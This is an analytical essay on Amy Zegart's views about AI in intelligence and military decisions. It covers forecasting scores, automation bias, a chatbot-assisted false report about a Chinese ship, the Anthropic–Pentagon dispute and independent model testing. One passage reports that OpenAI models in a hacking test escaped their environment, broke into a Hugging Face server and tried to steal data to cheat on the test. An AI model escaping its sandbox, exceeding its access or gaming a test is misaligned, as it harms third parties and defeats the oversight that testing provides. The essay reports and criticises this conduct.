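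Average scores are also a poor measure of how well a forecaster anticipates surprises. Imagine 100 crises, of which one ends in an attack. A forecaster who gives every crisis a 1 percent chance of attack gets a Brier score of 0.0099. Another, who gives a 20 percent chance to each of five crises, including the one that ends in an attack, and zero to the rest, scores 0.0080. A president would much prefer the second forecaster, yet the gap between their scores is only about a tenth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

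Zegart was very probably right when she said in early 2022 that machines were much worse than people at estimating an adversary's intentions. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and professional forecasters were still well ahead of the bots in mid-2025. But the bots had almost caught up by spring 2026, so the earlier gap does not show that machines cannot do it. Nobody has published a comparable test that uses secret reports or includes an adversary who is trying to fool the forecasters.

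### Move 37

Zegart also worries about adversaries who rely on algorithms themselves. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the company DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so strange, Zegart told the Combating Terrorism Center, that Lee left the room for 15 minutes and commentators said it was "not a human move." She found this alarming, though others were amazed by it. Many crises have turned into wars even though people were doing their best to understand other people. If one side acts on a machine's advice, the other may be unable to imagine why, and may respond to a threat that isn't there.

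The comparison with Go is limited. AlphaGo made its brilliant move after learning from an enormous number of practice games with fixed rules and a clear winner. No program can practice real nuclear crises like this, so a strange move in a crisis is more likely to be a mistake. That would hardly reassure the other side, which would still have to guess what the move meant. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that AI that is insecure or used for the wrong problem could feed bad information into decisions and cause unintended escalation.

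The Carnegie Endowment (2024), reporting on a crisis exercise, suggested that doubt about an adversary's use of AI could also slow decisions, because policymakers would have to work out whether and how AI was shaping the other side's actions. The delay might give them time to calm down, or it might leave a country unprepared for a real attack.

The example also partly undercuts Zegart's preference for human analysts. An analyst can try to understand Kim by imagining herself in his position, but this works less well if he is following a program's advice. Running similar programs many times might reveal more. In CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, researchers gave eight older language models foreign policy scenarios and found that some leaned toward escalation and others away from it. If such tendencies are stable, knowing which model an adversary uses would be valuable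 intelligence.

Zegart opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons because she thought "autonomous" was too hard to define and other states had no incentive to comply. But she thought a shared fear of accidental escalation might persuade rivals to discuss limits on their own use of these weapons, as nuclear powers did during the Cold War.

### Advising leaders

Leaders can now also ask AI directly about an adversary's intentions. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, published in *TIME* in November, Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns of "a real risk" that AI will amplify leaders' biases and return their own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis." For example, a president who leaves a summit convinced that a rival is sincere could describe the meeting to an AI model and receive a well-written case for trusting the rival. That case would look like a second opinion,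 but it would rest mainly on the president's own impression.

Some practitioners see much more promise in AI, provided it changes how analysts work. In The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, members of a team building a commercial intelligence service propose replacing occasional reports with estimates that models update continuously. Analysts would express their conclusions as probabilities, which the team would later score with the Brier method. If its forecasts of North Korean missile tests were consistently too high, for example, the team could check the analysts' recorded judgments to see whether they had given defectors too much weight.

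The practitioners say that their system makes accuracy measurable but doesn't guarantee improvement, and that they have no long track record yet. They also leave judgment to humans, because a model's explanation of its reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached its conclusion. Like Zegart and Yarhi-Milo, they worry about analysis that sounds more authoritative than it is.

Scoring forecasts could reduce the risk that Yarhi-Milo describes. If an AI adviser's forecasts were recorded, they would show whether it kept agreeing with a president who kept being wrong. But this works only for questions that get an answer reasonably often. Analysts can build up a record on whether Kim will test a missile in a given month. Neither people nor machines have any record of answering the far more important question of whether he would use a nuclear weapon if he thought his regime was about to fall.

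## Over-reliance on AI and who answers for decisions

In 2023, Zegart described two AI problems to Stanford HAI, "not enough AI" and "too much AI." Both can easily occur in the same agency. Its translators may be months behind on intercepted calls while an analyst pastes a chatbot's summary into a briefing without opening the reports.

Shortening approvals and rewarding staff for using AI can increase over-reliance, while adding checks against over-reliance can slow adoption. Zegart has mostly argued for more adoption. In the same interview, she said one cultural obstacle is that the new tools take human analysis out of some tasks altogether, which many intelligence officers find "very unsettling." Some of that unease may be sensible.

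Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to miss problems it does not flag. Zegart did not use the term in her 2022 or 2023 interviews. Her warning about countable data is different, because it applies even when the counts are accurate. An analyst with automation bias accepts a wrong count, or assumes a photograph is empty because the software flagged nothing in it, and only checking the software's work will correct such errors.

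Better software can make the problem worse. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 reports and 20 contain a serious error. Reviewers who check the sources catch 90 percent of the errors, so two get through. The agency then buys a model that makes half as many errors. Because reviewers now rarely find anything wrong, they start to skim and catch only 30 percent, so seven of the ten errors get through. These numbers are invented, but managers do have an incentive to allow skimming, because it saves time. Checking all 1,000 reports carefully would take 333 hours at 20 minutes each, while skimming them would take 33 hours at two minutes each.

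Agencies can also lose tools they depend on. When the Combating Terrorism Center asked about this, Zegart recommended non-technical backups, such as knowing how to use a paper map when GPS fails. For an analyst, the equivalent would be regular practice working from raw reports without a chatbot.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US military intelligence received a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. CNN disclosed the case on September 18, citing four sources. The military planned to intercept the ship, according to CNN's story as reported in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). But the report was "entirely false," according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess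 intelligence about the cargo, and officials found the error shortly before forces were due to board, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). These three outlets were retelling CNN's story, so they do not confirm it independently.

It remains unclear how the AI contributed to the error. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear parts, misread a genuine document, or repeated a planted false claim. Or it may have given a cautious answer that the analyst turned into a confident one. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, says only that the report was produced "with the help of" AI.

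Intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake before they had chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. The 2026 case shows that a chatbot can help one analyst produce a report convincing enough to set a military operation in motion, but given the Yinhe case, it doesn't show that AI makes false reports more common.

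It also shows that having a human involved guarantees little. The analyst was a human reviewer of the chatbot's work but did not stop the error. Other people then planned an operation based on the report. Each could reasonably assume that someone earlier had checked the evidence, and another person reading the same report would have added little protection. Going back to the original intelligence would have helped much more.

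People eventually caught the mistake, but how reassuring that is depends on whether a required check exposed it or an official just happened to know something about the ship. A required check would mean the agencies have a safeguard that works, though it worked late, and didn't just get lucky.

Responsibility is also harder to assign in a case like this. The analyst can answer for relying on the chatbot, and supervisors can answer for passing the report on. But a well-written report looks much the same whether it took a week or a minute to write, so the people who act on it may not know what to ask. Agencies could require analysts to mark which judgments came from software and which original reports they read themselves.

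### Productive friction

In her 2022 interview with the Combating Terrorism Center, Zegart said that the right amount of human involvement depends on the job. She wanted the Pentagon to start with logistics, maintenance and personnel, using AI to remove as much friction as possible. She wanted "productive friction" in combat, "at least as we're ironing out what the norms should be," so that commanders would pause to consider the law and ethics of what they were about to do.

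A pause is useful only if somebody uses it to ask a question that could change the decision. A commander who clicks "approve" on 40 recommended targets in an hour has 90 seconds for each, enough time to read a summary but not to find out whether a family lives next door. Approving targets this way slows the operation without adding any judgment. A shorter list with the evidence attached would give the commander a better chance of noticing a mistake.

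Zegart placed friction in combat and not in intelligence, but the ship case involved both, because a mistake at an analyst's desk nearly led to a boarding at sea. The operation also did not have to be immediate. A cargo ship traveling at 15 knots covers about 670 kilometers in a day, so officials probably had time to ask where the claim about its cargo came from.

### Breaking the rules in a crisis

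Her second argument for human control concerns crises. She told Stanford HAI in 2023 that AI is very good at following rules, whereas people are "really good at violating rules," and that people often avoid catastrophe by breaking a rule or an order. She wanted them to be free to do that.

She gave no example, but the best-known one is from September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at an early-warning center, received satellite alerts of American missile launches. His instructions were to report an attack, but he correctly reported a malfunction instead.

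Petrov's case shows why a person might be valuable in a chain of command, but it's weak evidence about how people usually behave. He is famous because his guess was correct. An officer also breaks the rules by ignoring a real attack or getting around a requirement that two people authorize a launch. Zegart's argument holds only if people break the right rules more often than the wrong ones, and a handful of famous cases can't show that.

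The other half of her comparison looks weaker after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in what it thought was a closed environment, but the models broke out and got into a server belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Colin Kahl, who directs Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, described the incident in the institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. He said the models were trying to steal information that would let them cheat on the test. Software that breaks rules to get a better score is no substitute for Petrov. Commanders also can't count on AI to stay within its orders, which is a further reason to keep people in control.

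### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Zegart's emphasis changed in early 2026, during a dispute over who may limit the military's use of AI. The podcaster Rob Wiblin says that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract that barred the military from using its AI for domestic mass surveillance and from letting AI alone decide to kill people. The Pentagon wanted "all lawful use" of Claude, according to a Hoover Institution podcast summary.

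Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a deadline at the end of February. Amodei answered that he could not agree "in good conscience." On February 27 Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Wiblin. Hours later the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, as Duffy notes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. OpenAI then made its own deal with the Pentagon and said it had obtained all the safety terms Anthropic wanted, and more.

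The same day, Zegart criticized Anthropic in an essay for Freedom Frequency, *You Should Have Moral Qualms about Anthropic's Qualms*. The economist David Henderson quotes her objection in *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*: the company's stand "lets one billionaire have an extraordinary say in our nation's defense." She conceded that the democratic system often works "slowly and poorly," but thought it should still decide.

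She repeated the argument on March 30 in Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues' *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (2026), a collection of short pieces by Stanford scholars. She wrote that a company "elected by nobody," with its own values and financial interests, should not set the terms on which the government protects its citizens. She compared Anthropic to a firm that makes one part of the F-35 fighter and demands a veto over how the aircraft is used in war. She also attacked Amodei's insistence on keeping humans in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a system's action beforehand. AI already outperforms people in some combat scenarios, she wrote, so rigid rules could put the United States at a disadvantage. Her example was a system that intercepts an incoming nuclear missile on its own.

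Amodei agreed that Anthropic had no democratic mandate. In remarks quoted in *Big Tech's War on Democracy*, published in Compact, he said that "in a narrow set of cases" AI can undermine democratic values, and that crossing his company's limits would be "contrary to American values." But he didn't think a company and the Pentagon should settle the question on their own. "I think Congress needs to act here," he said, adding that Congress is slow.

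Zegart and Amodei both want elected officials to make the rules, but they disagree about what should happen before Congress does. Zegart thinks the military may do whatever existing law allows in the meantime, while Amodei thinks a supplier may withhold its product from the few uses it considers most dangerous. An appointed cabinet secretary made the demand, which complicates Zegart's appeal to elected government. He answers to an elected president, but Congress had not voted on the question. The day before Hegseth acted, Castro (2026) argued in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* that lawmakers should take it up.

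Existing law may also be a poor guide. Curtis Langlotz, a professor of radiology who wrote the opening piece in the Stanford collection, points out that a decade ago analysts could read only a tiny fraction of the intelligence the government gathered. He asks whether the same rules should apply now that AI can sift as much material as thousands of people could. This is the ability Zegart most wants the agencies to have. She dismissed talk of mass surveillance as "misleading fear-mongering," arguing that the Pentagon's intelligence work is directed abroad and subject to law and oversight. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher in the same collection, replies in effect that the NSA's secret collection after September 11 also took in Americans' communications, and that the government can now buy much of the data it once needed a warrant to get.

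### The case for the company

Henderson thinks Zegart misdescribes the dispute. He argues that Anthropic was saying what it would refuse to sell rather than dictating defense policy, and that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. He compares the company to a young man, also unelected, who decides not to join the army because he dislikes how it might use him. Henderson thinks such refusals hold governments to account in a way that voting often does not, because a government needs volunteers to fight its war.

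The comparison works better for one recruit among millions than for one of very few suppliers. In 2023 Zegart worried that only "a tiny handful of large corporations" could build the most advanced models. If all of them refused the same task, the military could not do it, whatever voters wanted. Even one refusal can matter if commanders already depend on the product, as they did in Iran. But OpenAI took Anthropic's place, and if OpenAI's account of the terms is right, the Pentagon accepted limits like those it had rejected. That weakens the claim that Anthropic was exercising a veto.

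A government can be right to refuse a company's demands and still be wrong to punish it. Langlotz took this position, saying that private firms should not determine military strategy and that officials should not threaten a firm's existence over its values. Wiblin says most people agree that simply ending the contract would have been fine. Zegart's March piece discussed the company's conduct but not the penalty. She sits on the board of Kratos, so she has a stake in how the Pentagon treats its suppliers, although it isn't obvious which side of this dispute that would lead her to favor.

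Her position is also hard to reconcile with what she told the Combating Terrorism Center. She complained of engineers who said that ethics was somebody else's job and "we just create stuff," and she wanted people in industry to think about harmful uses of their products while they were still creating them. Anthropic had thought about such uses and written limits on two of them into a contract. Zegart could answer that thinking about harm gives a company no right to decide for the government. But a company has little reason to look hard for dangerous uses if it must sell its product for them anyway.

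### Whether her views on human control are consistent

Langlotz describes a fighter pilot who switches on an autopilot that then makes split-second decisions about maneuvers and targets. The pilot chose to start it, but nobody approves each shot, which makes "human in the loop" look much less clear than either side supposed.

Missile defense can work the same way. A commander might authorize a system in advance to shoot down any missile on course for an American city. No human would be in the loop when the interceptor launched, but the commander would still have to answer for the order and its limits. Zegart can therefore reject a rule requiring last-moment approval and still want an identifiable person to be responsible. Anthropic's restriction, as Wiblin describes it, probably would not have forbidden her example anyway, because shooting down a warhead is not a decision to kill people.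 A contract would also have to define "autonomous", which is the difficulty she had raised against a treaty.

On the most sympathetic reading, Zegart thinks people should judge what an adversary intends and whether to use force, because those decisions allow time for thought, but machines may act alone in split-second defense, when a human would be too slow. Her 2022 call for friction fits this reading, especially since she proposed it for a period when the norms were still unsettled.

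But this reading does not quite match her words. In March 2026 she wrote that rigid rules could hurt the United States "even for purely defensive actions," which suggests that her argument extends beyond missile defense, her easiest example. The dispute with Anthropic also showed that the norms were hardly settled by then, so by her own condition the friction should still have applied.

Zegart has said that "analysis has to be faster" as well as decisions, and that a president might have only 13 minutes. This creates a deeper difficulty, because at that pace the boundary between analysis and split-second defense starts to disappear. Petrov was doing both when he had to work out what the alerts meant before the missiles could arrive.

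The harm a mistake could do would be a better test of what to delegate than the time available. An automatic defense acting on the alerts of 1983 would have fired interceptors at nothing, wasting them and perhaps alarming Moscow or Washington. An automatic retaliation would have started a nuclear war. Both decisions are urgent, but only the first is reasonable to delegate. Boarding a Chinese ship is much less dangerous than a nuclear strike, but it is hard to undo, so by this test a person should check the original evidence first. Zegart has not proposed this test, but it would fit both her missile interceptor example and her idea of productive friction.

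### Independent testing

Whoever sets the rules needs to know how reliable the models are. In 2023 Zegart objected that companies were checking their own products voluntarily, which she compared to "having students grade their own homework." She wanted universities, including her own institute, to be able to stress-test large language models before release. In an October 2026 podcast, she and Kahl discussed why the most advanced models need independent testing and what the Hugging Face breach shows about the concentration of power in companies (Morgan, 2026, *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power*).

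This is consistent with her criticism of Anthropic, because in both cases she does not want a private company to judge its own technology. An outside test could also have improved the February argument. If the question was whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets, an independent evaluator would have had less of a stake in the answer than the Pentagon or Anthropic.

Some of what she asked for has since happened. Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, told Kahl in the summer that the government was now testing the safeguards on powerful models open to general use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that leading companies had committed by September to giving outside evaluators access, and examines how to make the results useful. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the speed of development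 and the cost of computing are making this work harder for researchers. The Hugging Face breach also complicates Zegart's hope of catching problems before release, because the models did the damage during a test.

Automation bias depends on the person using the model, so evaluators would have to test analysts and software together. They could give working analysts old cases, let them use a chatbot, and plant a false claim in some of its answers, such as a cargo that the shipping records do not support. They would then measure how many of the false claims reached the final reports, and whether that number rose when the analysts had an hour instead of a day.
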